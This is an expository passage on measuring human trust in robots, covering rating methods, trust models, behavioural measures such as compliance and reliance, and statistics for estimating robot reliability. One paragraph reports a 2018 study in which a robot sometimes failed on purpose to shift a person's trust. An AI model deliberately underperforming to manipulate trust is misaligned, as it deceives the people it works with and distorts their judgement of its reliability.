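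People gave the advice an average weight of 0.57 while it was accurate, 0.32 when the researchers made it much worse, and 0.46 after they restored its accuracy. Strictly, this weight measures reliance rather than trust. People's first guesses had improved a little by the end, which could justify using the advice less. But their second guesses were worse than in the first phase, so relying less on the advice made them less accurate.

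The "averaging" in the title refers to how people combined the advice with their own guess, not to how they added up the machine's past performance. Of the 89 people in the first phase, 63 were best described as moving a constant fraction of the way towards the advice, however far it was from their guess. The machine's record changed that fraction, mostly after people had seen the right answers. On the first bad recommendation, before any feedback on it, the average fraction fell only from 0.59 to 0.50.

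### The effect of being asked

Asking people to rate their trust more often shows in more detail how it changes, but each rating interrupts the work. Lewis and colleagues consider full questionnaires too intrusive to use during a task, so researchers who want repeated ratings mostly use a single question or a slider.

Asking people to rate their trust repeatedly works well when the task has natural breaks. In a 2021 laboratory experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 people tried to recognise pictures with the help of an on-screen aid and rated their trust in it after each of 40 trials. The trials took about nine minutes, so people gave a rating roughly every 13 seconds. These ratings showed that the aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did, and that a failure reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. Ratings this frequent would not be practical in continuous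 work, such as packing boxes in a warehouse.

Researchers can instead let people choose when to rate their trust. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 students directed a simulated robot arm on a space station and could move a trust slider whenever they liked. The arm ran either a program that always put blocks in the right place or one that got half of them wrong. When students moved the slider, they raised it by 16 points on average with the accurate program and lowered it by 15 with the other.

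The students rated their trust on a slider during only 556 of 2,061 grasps, most often during the last of the four grasps in a trial. After each of the first three, they had only about ten seconds before the next one started. If a student didn't touch the slider, their trust may have stayed the same, or they may have been too busy to record a change. A researcher who draws a flat line between ratings is assuming that trust stayed the same.

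Regular prompts avoid these gaps but may influence the answers. Someone who has to report their trust every minute may start looking for reasons to change it, and may watch the robot more closely than usual. Dekarske and colleagues made the slider optional partly for this reason. They also never moved it back to the middle, because a reset might have prompted a student to give a rating when their trust hadn't changed. The optional slider could still draw attention, and one student moved it to see whether it would affect the robot.

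### Predicting trust from successes and failures

A model can predict trust between ratings from what the robot did. Yang and colleagues describe one such model, in which a person's trust at any moment follows a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The curve's shape depends on two numbers, alpha (α), which represents the person's good experiences with the robot so far, and beta (β), which represents the bad ones.

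The inputs are the outcomes of the robot's attempts. The distribution is the hidden state, so called because nobody can observe it directly. After each success, the model adds a fixed weight to α, and after each failure it adds another fixed weight to β. The output is the average of the distribution:

estimated trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose a worker starts with α = 6 and β = 2, which gives an estimated trust of 0.75. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 3 to β. After two successful picks, α is 8 and trust is 8/10, or 0.80. Then the robot drops an item, β rises to 5, and trust falls to 8/13, or 0.62. The robot now needs 12 successes in a row to bring α to 20 and trust back to 0.80.

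The model therefore reproduces the finding that failures affect trust more than successes do. Its trust estimate also changes less with each new pick as α and β grow. Because people differ, a researcher has to fit the starting values and weights to each person's earlier ratings.

Unequal weights have a consequence for calibration. If the robot's reliability is r, the estimate eventually settles near:

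(success weight × r) / (success weight × r + failure weight × (1 − r))

If successes have a weight of 1, failures have a weight of 3, and the robot succeeds 80% of the time, the estimate settles at 0.8/1.4, or about 57%. With equal weights, it would settle at 80%. If points on the scale corresponded to success rates, a worker with the unequal weights would undertrust the robot however long they watched it. But the weights come from ratings, so a heavy weight on failures may partly reflect how people use a slider.

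*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) applies the same idea within a single task. Its model updates its trust estimate at every time step, based on the robot's performance at that point. In one successful run, the estimate fell from about 16% to below 10% and then rose to about 21% by the end. In another run, it dropped because the robot approached an obstacle too quickly. The model assumes that trust depends mainly on the robot's performance, so it would not predict the rise in trust after the four-legged robot's apology, or the recovery of trust in a bathing robot that kept making errors.

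### Inferring trust from what people do

OPTIMo, a model that Xu and Dudek published in 2015, tracks trust using the operator's behaviour as well as the robot's performance. Lewis and colleagues explain that it combines indirect evidence, such as how often and in what way the operator interacts with the robot, with occasional direct questions about trust.

A model can use Bayes' rule to infer trust from a worker's actions. Suppose it starts with an 80% chance that the worker's trust is high, and that workers with high trust step in on 10% of picks while workers with low trust step in on 50%. If the worker steps in, the calculation gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for high trust and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for low trust, so the chance that trust is high falls to 0.08/0.18, or 44%. If the worker leaves the robot alone, that chance rises to 88%. OPTIMo is more elaborate, but it also infers trust from the worker's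 actions.

The weak point is the assumption that people's actions reflect their trust. *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, by Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, looked for live signs of lost trust in data from the 2012 slalom experiment, in which the robot's operators heard an audio warning after each wrong turn. Among people who changed modes in response to a warning, those who let more warnings build up before switching reported lower trust after the run (a correlation of −0.40), which makes the number of warnings a promising signal. But these people also spent more of the run in the fully autonomous mode (a correlation of 0.42), so a model that treated use of that mode as a sign of trust would have wrongly rated them as more trusting. Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that people couldn't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier way to drive.

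The 2013 experiment points to the same problem. When the robot displayed its confidence, operators changed how they divided control between themselves and the robot, but their reported trust did not change. A model that inferred trust from mode switches could have wrongly detected a change in trust.

People's trust in a robot can also depend on what others tell them. *TIP* (2023) models teams with several people and several robots, where trust can spread from one person to another. Its model predicted trust more accurately than a version that used only direct experience. In the warehouse, a worker who has never seen the robot fail may still distrust it because a colleague complained about it at lunch.

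Errors in these estimates matter more if the robot acts on them. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) tested its model with 201 people in simulation and 20 people with a physical robot. The robot chose its actions partly according to the person's estimated trust, and sometimes failed on purpose to change that trust in a way that would help the team later. If the estimate is too high, a robot like this could fail on purpose when the person's trust was already right.

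### Models trained on people's answers

Other researchers train a program to recognise trust from physical signals. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) had 14 people work with a physical robot arm to mix coarse salt, which stood in for hazardous chemicals. The person held a beaker while the arm poured from another. Sensors recorded people's movements, which the researchers used to calculate how quickly people reacted, whether they faced the task, how far they shifted position and how well their speed matched the arm's. Each person did the task 16 times with different robot movements. After every round but the first, they chose which of two movements better promoted their trust.

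The best program predicted these choices with 84% accuracy, where guessing would get about half right. However, the researchers had only 210 real comparisons, so they generated 630 artificial ones and labelled each according to the five real ones most similar to it. A program can easily learn patterns created by the labelling method, so the accuracy for new people could be lower.

The signals also related to trust differently from person to person. Closer attention to the task went with greater trust in a movement for one participant and less trust for another. The program predicts only which of two movements a person prefers, so it can't determine whether that person trusts the robot too much.

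This method is also circular in a more general way, because Campagna and colleagues had only people's own statements to use as correct answers when training the program. If someone chose a movement because it was faster or more comfortable, the program learned to predict speed or comfort instead of trust. *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction* (Alzahrani, 2025) likewise combines trust perception scores with physiological signals. A model that learns to reproduce such scores will also reproduce their errors.

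A model could, for example, predict scores on Schaefer's short form perfectly, continuously and without interrupting anyone. Its scores for the picking robot would still be lower because the robot can't talk, so a worker whose expectations are exactly right would appear to undertrust it. If the training scores were collected at the end of each shift, the model would also learn the effects of recent events on memory. Better sensors wouldn't fix these problems, because high accuracy only means close agreement with the questionnaire.

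To avoid circularity, researchers need to check a trust model against something other than the kind of answer it was trained on. They could lower the robot's reliability without announcing it and see whether the model's estimate falls, or they could compare the estimate with a bet. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people online videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and after each video had them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. A person who wants to win should choose the robot only if they think it will succeed more than half the time. The bets showed that perceived reliability recovered after a failure once people had seen the robot succeed, even without an apology. A single bet is a crude measure for a robot that succeeds on 95% of its picks, but it can be checked against the robot's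 performance.

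## What do people's actions toward a robot show?

When a worker stops a picking robot, or walks off and leaves it running, a researcher can record the action without asking questions that interrupt the worker or rely on their memory at the end of the shift. It is harder to work out why the worker did it. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes this as the main drawback of behavioural measures, because researchers have to decide that an action represents trust and then show that it does.

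### What researchers count

Suppose the picking robot has a warning light that comes on when its software predicts a dropped item. In one shift, the robot attempts 200 picks. The light comes on for 30 of them, and the worker steps in on 24 of those. It stays off for the other 170, and the worker leaves the robot alone on 153 and steps in on 17. These counts give four different rates:

- compliance = 24 / 30 = 80%
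- reliance in the narrow sense = 153 / 170 = 90%
- agreement with the light = (24 + 153) / 200 = 88.5%
- intervention rate = (24 + 17) / 200 = 20.5%

Compliance is acting when the robot raises an alarm or recommends an action, and reliance in the narrow sense is holding back when it signals that nothing is wrong. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) measured both in people who searched images of bags with a computer aid. Compliance was the share of "target present" results after which people rejected the bag, and reliance in the narrow sense was the share of "target absent" results after which they passed it.

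Researchers also use several other measures. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) lists nine behavioural measures from studies of automated systems. Kohn and colleagues left "robot" out of their search terms to keep the results manageable. The table below covers the measures that matter most for robots and adds two others, use of autonomous mode and gaze. Kohn and colleagues class gaze as a physiological measure.

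| Measure | Usual calculation | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with advice | Answers that match the robot's advice / answers given after advice | Reaching the same answer alone |
| Compliance | Alarms or recommendations acted on / all alarms or recommendations | A rule that people must respond, or a response that costs nothing |
| Reliance in the narrow sense | Occasions of holding back while the robot signals no problem / all such occasions | Inattention, other work |
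| Delegation | Tasks given to the robot / tasks the person could have kept | Tedious manual work |
| Use of autonomous mode | Time in autonomous mode / total time | Difficult manual control, reluctance to switch |
| Intervention rate | Occasions when the person takes over, stops or corrects the robot / all occasions | The robot's failures, rules, boredom |
| Time to intervene | Time of the takeover minus time the problem began | Expertise, distraction |
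| Checking | Occasions when the person checks the robot's work / chances to check | Cost of checking, boredom |
| Gaze | Time spent looking at the robot or its display / total time | Curiosity, movement, demands of other tasks |

The catalogue also includes how well a person and machine perform together, and how much money people invest in a machine in an economic game. Joint performance is an especially indirect sign of trust because a skilled worker can do well while ignoring the robot.

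### Agreement and delegation

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people waited for a robot to indicate its recommended answer to each puzzle before giving their own. Anyone who would have chosen that answer anyway counts as agreeing with the robot. To tell whether the advice changed someone's answer, researchers can ask for an answer both before and after the advice, and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. Suppose someone's final answers match the robot's on eight puzzles out of ten, but the person had already chosen the robot's answer on six of those eight. The person switched to the robot's answer on two of the four puzzles where they first disagreed, so the robot changed their answer 50% of the time rather than 80%.

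Delegation happens before the task starts, when a person hands it to the robot. Kohn and colleagues consider this a strong sign of trust because the person actively gives up control, whereas someone can fail to intervene without deciding anything. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people chose on each trial whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or to steer it remotely. They also had to count medicines, so someone who doubted the robot might still have delegated a delivery to get back to counting.

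One robot's reliability can also affect how much people use another. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two simulated drones. When one was unreliable, people trusted and used the other less, even though it worked perfectly. Their behaviour reflected their trust here, but a researcher who examined only the perfect drone could not have explained why they trusted it less.

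Using autonomous mode is like delegating, except that the person can usually switch back and forth. The drivers in the 2012 slalom experiment may have stayed in this mode simply because it was easier. Kohn and colleagues cite a proposal by Lee and Moray that operators prefer manual control but dislike switching. If so, the share of time in each mode depends partly on which mode the robot starts in, so researchers should start half the participants in each.

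### Stepping in

A high intervention rate can mean that people distrust the robot, or that the robot often needs help. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and were asked to step in when they judged that it was failing or making too little progress. Over about 2,000 runs, the robot was making less progress just before takeovers than at other times, so people were responding to its difficulties. If the intervention rate doubled between two such sessions, the robot might have got stuck twice as often while people's trust stayed the same.

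Rules also produce interventions. If a warehouse requires workers to stop the robot whenever someone enters its work area, the number of stops partly measures how often people walk in. Boredom may also lead workers to intervene. Kohn and colleagues mention some evidence that people with too little to do routinely check automation, and a bored worker might take over a few picks for the same reason. A worker who never steps in may trust the robot, or may be looking at a phone instead of watching it.

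The timing of an intervention is more informative if everyone sees the robot do the same thing. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each recording ran until the person intervened by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with a reference time, ten seconds after the robot got stuck. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five with substantial experience.

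Jiang and colleagues suggest that people familiar with the robot gave it more time to free itself. These people may have trusted the robot more, or they may have been better at telling a pause from a real failure, and the timing alone can't show which. The analysis appears to treat the 108 missions as independent, although each person contributed four, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

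Kohn and colleagues list two other measures of time, which researchers interpret in opposite ways. When a person is slow to accept a recommendation, researchers usually infer distrust, because the person seems to be thinking it over. They may infer high trust from a slow reaction to an emergency, because the person apparently wasn't watching, but Kohn and colleagues say the evidence for this link is mixed.

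### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, separated compliance from reliance in the narrow sense because an alarm gives people information even when it is silent. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains the distinction using the alarm's positive predictive value, the chance that there is a problem when it sounds, and its negative predictive value, the chance that there is no problem when it is silent.

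Suppose the picking robot's light came on for 30 of 200 picks, and that 15 of those 30 picks and five of the other 170 would have ended in a dropped item. The positive predictive value is 15/30, or 50%, and the negative predictive value is 165/170, or 97%. The worker has good reason to doubt the light when it is on, but little reason to watch the robot when the light is off.

False alarms lower the positive predictive value, so they should reduce compliance. Misses lower the negative predictive value, so they should reduce reliance in the narrow sense. In theory, neither kind of error should affect the other behaviour, because an alarm that often sounds for no reason may still sound for every real problem. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) reported two experiments with a simulated drone and concluded that the two behaviours were relatively independent.

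*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this more thoroughly, with many more errors. The experiment didn't use a robot. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, and the other three each had a different one. Of the 80 scored trials, 40 contained a failure. One alarm was perfect. Another caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

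Dixon and colleagues reported separately how often people agreed with each alarm when it was right and when it was wrong. Weighting these figures by the number of trials gives the overall rates below:

| Alarm | Compliance | Reliance in the narrow sense | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 93% | 0.41 s |
| Many false alarms | 67% | 92% | 1.69 s |
| Many misses | 100% | 48% | 0.37 s |

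These rates fit Meyer's theory almost perfectly. False alarms reduced compliance and misses reduced reliance in the narrow sense, and each hardly affected the other measure. But people's joystick performance did not fit the theory. People whose alarm gave many false alarms followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect alarm, even on trials when the alarm stayed silent. Silence from this alarm always meant that nothing was wrong, so they could safely have ignored the gauge. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were checking it anyway.

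If this is right, reliance in the narrow sense fell despite the 92% agreement in the table. People gave the same answer as the silent alarm, but only after looking for themselves, and the agreement rate doesn't measure that effort. However, this alarm sounded on nine trials out of ten, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that so many interruptions may themselves have disrupted the joystick task.

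Eye tracking provides more direct evidence of checking. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where 39 student pilots looked while flying a simulated drone. During quieter periods, pilots with no alarm spent 13.0% of their time looking at the system gauges, compared with 5.7% for pilots with a perfect alarm. The figure was 18.6% with an alarm that tended to miss failures and 11.3% with one that tended to give false alarms. The alarm with frequent false alarms therefore reduced gauge checking very little, although it caught nearly every failure.

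False alarms also delayed the pilots' first look at the gauges after an alert. When busy, they took about 16 seconds to look with the alarm that tended to give false alarms, but only four with the one that tended to miss failures. These delays measure compliance, while the share of looking time when the alarm is silent measures reliance in the narrow sense, so a single eye tracker can measure both. However, a worker may watch the picking robot because its arm is moving or because it is new, rather than to check its work.

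### Comparing people with their own habits

Some people are quick to see problems, with or without an alarm. A worker who stops the robot on every pick would have a compliance rate of 100%, even if they never noticed the warning light.

Wiczorek and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how people behaved without any alarm. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images and reported either "threat" or "no threat". In some blocks of trials, a red or green cue appeared before each image. The researchers calculated each person's threshold for reporting a threat:

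c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here the hit rate is the share of real threats the person reported, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless images the person reported as threats. The function z converts each percentage to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower c means the person is more willing to report a threat. Compliance is c without cues minus c after a red cue, and reliance in the narrow sense is c after a green cue minus c without cues.

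If someone without cues reports 70% of real threats and 30% of harmless images as threats, the two z values cancel out and c is 0. If the same person reports 84% of real threats and 50% of harmless images as threats after a red cue, c is −0.5 and compliance is 0.5. A person who reports threats at the same rates with and without the cue has a compliance of 0, however often they agree with it.

With this measure, false alarms affected both behaviours. People showed reliance in the narrow sense when 95% of red cues were right but not when 75% were, although 90% of green cues were right in both conditions. Compliance didn't depend on how accurate the green cues were. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reported the same pattern in response times, but not in people's stated confidence.

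Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat than of reporting one wrongly, and so stop trusting silence as soon as they have any doubts about the system. Another possible explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so do more damage to people's general opinion of the alarm. This seems less likely, because the researchers made both cues equally visible and told people after every trial whether they had been right.

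### Similar trust, opposite behaviour

Later experiments raise doubts about whether these behaviours measure trust. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested 88 people on a flight task with a secondary alarm system. As Meyer's theory predicts, false alarms reduced compliance but not reliance in the narrow sense, while misses reduced such reliance but not compliance. Changes in reported trust could explain the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured no such role for trust in the effect of misses on reliance in the narrow sense. People may have learned that silence was uninformative and started watching the display, without changing their general attitude to the system.

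In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor a simulated drone with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. The aid tended to give false alarms for some people and to miss collisions for others, and the researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable. People complied more with the aid that tended to miss collisions and relied more, in the narrow sense, on the one that tended to give false alarms. Reported trust fell by a similar amount with both.

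A researcher who had measured only compliance might have concluded that people had more trust in the aid that missed collisions, while one who had measured only reliance in the narrow sense might have concluded the opposite. The questionnaires supported neither conclusion. Researchers studying a warehouse robot should therefore report compliance and reliance separately, along with the number of false alarms and misses.

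The 2026 result doesn't settle whether false alarms also reduce reliance in the narrow sense. That would require a comparison with an aid that made no errors. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the rates showed the same contrast between the two faulty alarms, even though false alarms seem to have affected both behaviours.

Such studies are harder to compare because some papers swap the two terms. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, use "reliance" for agreeing when a computer finds a tumour and "compliance" for agreeing when it finds none. They therefore report that misses in Dixon and colleagues' experiment affected only compliance, where Dixon and colleagues had written "reliance". Kohn and colleagues instead call reliance a passive form of compliance. Readers need to check what the researchers counted, because the name of the measure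 may not tell them.

### What the design of an experiment allows

Letting a robot carry on is evidence of trust only if the person could lose something by it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, people watched a robot clear a table and could either let it pick up each object or step in. The points at stake depended on the object:

| Outcome | Water bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
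|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the robot succeeds with the wine glass, leaving it alone earns 3p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. For the fish can, the threshold is 67%. Failing with the bottle loses no points, so even someone who expects the robot to fail nearly every time should let it try. A researcher therefore learns almost nothing from people who leave the robot alone with the bottle. With the glass, the same choice suggests that they think the robot will succeed more than three times out of four, provided they care only about points.

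People also need to see the robot fail. In this study's first round of data collection, the robot always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. Someone who had judged the robot correctly and someone who wasn't paying attention would both have left it alone and earned full points. Such an experiment can show undertrust, as when people stopped the robot from moving the wine glass, but not whether people would notice a failing robot. The researchers later added a round in which the robot failed often.

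The person also needs a real alternative. In the medicine study, people could steer the robot themselves, so letting it drive was a choice. If the picking robot handles crates that no worker can lift, workers' use of it shows only that the crates have to be moved. Some studies ask about delegation instead of observing it. Naderi and colleagues, for example, asked people at the end whether they would delegate a similar task to the four-legged robot again. Their answers are stated intentions, and some may say yes only to be polite.

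Checking the robot must also have a real downside. Zuniga and colleagues had 60 students operate a drill in a simulated mine, where a tone signalled that a cart in another window was full. The students responded to about 97% of the tones, and this rate barely changed whether the system gave false alarms 3% or 15% of the time. Drilling earned three minerals a second and a full cart earned 100, so a quick look was worthwhile with any of the systems. The researchers concluded that the students probably ignored the differences between systems because checking had no real downside. Other experimenters have added one, such as a 30-second penalty for each check.

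Finally, the number of choices each person makes limits what a researcher can conclude. In a simulated evacuation, each person may get only one chance to follow the robot. If 60 out of 100 people follow it, perhaps 60 would always follow it and 40 never would, or perhaps all 100 were undecided. Jiang and colleagues allowed one intervention per mission, which made the timing easy to compare but also meant that a participant who wanted to stop could end the mission by intervening.

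A researcher can learn more from repeated choices if their order is recorded. A worker who steps in on only the first 20 of 200 picks in a shift and a worker who steps in on every tenth pick both have an intervention rate of 10%. The first worker may have come to trust the robot, while the second may be following a schedule for spot checks.

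## How is the robot's actual reliability established?

A calibration score compares a person's trust with the robot's actual reliability, so a researcher needs to know how often the robot succeeds before judging that trust too high or too low. In the examples so far, we set the picking robot's success rate at 80%. Trust researchers also often set or assume this rate instead of measuring it.

### Scripts, hidden operators and stated accuracy

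The easiest way to know how often a robot fails is to decide it in advance. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021) did this with a virtual robot arm, which 32 people saw through a mixed-reality headset. The arm's task was to loosen the four screws on each of five car batteries. The first battery had only normal screws, and the number of rusty ones rose until all four on the last battery were rusty. In the unreliable condition, the arm loosened every normal screw and failed on every rusty one.

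If the arm attempted all 20 screws, it succeeded on ten of them. The script determined this 50% success rate, and the researchers could have changed it by adding another battery. Scripted failures are a good way to find out whether trust falls when a robot fails, because every participant has much the same experience. But they can't show whether people trust a real disassembly robot too much, because that depends on how often the real robot fails.

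A hidden operator creates the same problem with a physical robot. In the betting study by Violette and colleagues, a person controlled the robot arm remotely in every video, and the researchers did not tell the viewers. Viewers' bets on the next video could be right or wrong, but the arm had no success rate of its own for them to estimate.

Researchers can also tell people how reliable the robot is. Alhaji and colleagues told participants that the arm would certainly manage normal screws but might not manage rusty ones, and scripted the arm to match. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people worked online with a simulated robot that could drive itself across a grid of obstacles. The researchers simulated 100 runs for each layout and summarised the results for participants in a phrase, from "very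 bad" to "very good" confidence. Some participants got a phrase chosen at random instead.

The researchers also degraded some of the robots so that they followed their normal driving program only half the time and otherwise moved at random. According to the paper, the 100 simulations used the normal program. If so, even the phrases based on simulations may have been too favourable for a degraded robot. A stated accuracy shows what people had reason to expect, but a researcher needs a record of actual runs to check whether it was correct.

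### Sixteen successes in 20 trials

Measuring a robot's reliability requires running it repeatedly and counting its successes. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, point out that the true success rate of a learned policy (a control program the robot acquires from examples or practice) is unknown and depends on the range of starting conditions. Trials can only estimate this rate. Because a person has to reset the scene after each trial, researchers typically run between 10 and 60 trials per setting.

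Suppose the picking robot succeeds with 16 of 20 items in a test, or 80%. A robot that succeeds 65% of the time in the long run would do at least this well in about 12% of such tests, so the result doesn't rule out a reliability of 65%.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, uses a version called the Wilson interval:

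(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is about 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval narrows slowly as trials are added:

| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

Twenty trials are too few to show that a worker who estimates the robot's reliability at 65% or 90% is miscalibrated. After 100 trials with the same success rate, the researcher could reasonably say that a worker who estimates 65% underestimates the robot.

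A perfect record also leaves some uncertainty about a robot's reliability. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower limit of 83.2% for the success rate of a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials, so the robot might still fail about one time in six.

Comparing two robots takes even more trials. According to the same survey, a researcher needs about 356 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. In a study of trust sensitivity, if participants equally trust two real robots that scored 12 and 14 out of 20, the participants may be insensitive to reliability, or the robots may be equally reliable.

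These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated, for example because they share a setup or an operator. If a loose suction cup causes ten failures in one morning, the researcher has really observed one fault, and the interval will be too narrow.

Trust researchers can't always get a better reliability figure from the robotics literature. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands and found that only 70 reported how many trials they ran. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, ran each policy ten times on each task. It puts the uncertainty for a single task at about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about individual tasks. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of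 Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, ran 50 trials on physical robots for each combination of task, policy and condition, and still warned that they could miss small effects. They see a significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise.

### What one worker has seen

Even if the researcher knows that the robot succeeds on 80% of picks in the long run, individual workers will have seen different success rates. If many workers each watch ten picks, about 11% will see no failures and about 12% will see four or more.

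Suppose two of these workers start with no idea how good the robot is and treat every success rate as equally likely. Their best estimate after watching is then:

(successes + 1) / (picks + 2)

The worker who saw ten successes should expect a success rate of 11/12, or 92%, and the worker who saw six should expect 7/12, or 58%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the first overestimates the robot's long-run reliability by 12 percentage points and the second underestimates it by 22.

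Researchers should therefore record both the robot's long-run reliability and what each participant saw it do. They need the long-run rate to tell whether a participant's expectations will suit next month's work, and the participant's own record to tell whether those expectations were a sensible response to the evidence. Without that record, a researcher could mistake an unlucky run of trials for poor judgement.

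Workers can also distort the record by stepping in, because when a worker stops a pick, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. If workers mostly stop the robot when it reaches for floppy bags, the picks it completes will mostly be easy ones, and its success rate on those will overstate its reliability. To avoid this, the researcher can run the robot on the same mix of items with nobody stepping in.

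### One average for easy and hard tasks

A picking robot that succeeds with 96% of boxes and 64% of bags averages 80% only when half the items are bags. In an aisle where three quarters of the items are bags, the same robot averages 72%. A worker there who estimates its reliability at 72% is right, but would seem to undertrust the robot by eight points if the researcher compared that estimate with the 80% from an evenly mixed test.

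Differences between tasks can be much larger than this. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) tested seven policies on low-cost physical arms, with 12 tasks and about 30 trials of each. The best policy succeeded in 47.6% of its trials overall, but its rate ranged from 0% at pushing a cable into a holder to 86% at passing a cube between two arms and dropping it into a basket. Its rate was within ten points of its average on only three of the 12 tasks.

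Reliability can also change when the task stays the same but the surroundings change. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested, in simulation, ten models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 97% of the time under standard conditions, 92% with a different background, 60% with a different camera view, and 37% with a different starting position for the arm. A worker could easily misjudge which changes matter most, expecting a new tabletop to cause failures and overlooking a bumped camera.

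Newer models still have this weakness. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded 69.7% of the time across the changes in the same benchmark. It succeeded 88.6% of the time with reworded instructions, but only 9.8% when the camera moved.

Tests on physical robots show similar variation. With cameras in positions not used in training, the method in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) succeeded in all 30 trials of a task with a laptop lid but in only 14 of 30 with a headphone stand. Some reported drops could be due to chance. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), one policy's success rate fell from 18% in familiar conditions to 8% in changed ones, but each task had only five trials, so these rates represent roughly nine successes in 50 trials and three in 40.

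*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganised the lab, the researchers ran it eight more times from the same starting positions of the shirt, and it failed every time. A robot with a true success rate of 65% would fail eight times in a row only about twice in 10,000 attempts, so something in the room had probably changed its reliability. If a trust researcher had measured the robot before the reorganisation and tested participants afterwards, every calibration score would have been based on the wrong success rate.

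Keeping test conditions fixed helps make results repeatable. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) standardised the hardware, lighting and scene resets for their tests on physical robots so that every policy would face consistent conditions. But even a repeatable figure applies only to the conditions of the test. The TRI team made their tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50% because these are the most useful for comparing policies. They note that they could easily have raised or lowered the rates by changing the difficulty. A benchmark score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the robot's reliability with the items participants will see and in the room where they will see them.

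### What counts as a failure

People can watch the same attempt and disagree about whether the robot succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated while lowering the cup, and tipped it over on the table. Two of the researchers considered this a failure and a third considered it a success. Ordinary viewers can also disagree with researchers. In the betting study, 42% of viewers mistook one wrong action for a success.

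Published success criteria differ just as widely. Abuelsamen found that 98 of the 113 papers on robot hands stated a criterion, and no two were the same. One paper counted a grasp as successful if the robot held the object above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second in simulation. The same hand could have very different measured reliability under these two criteria.

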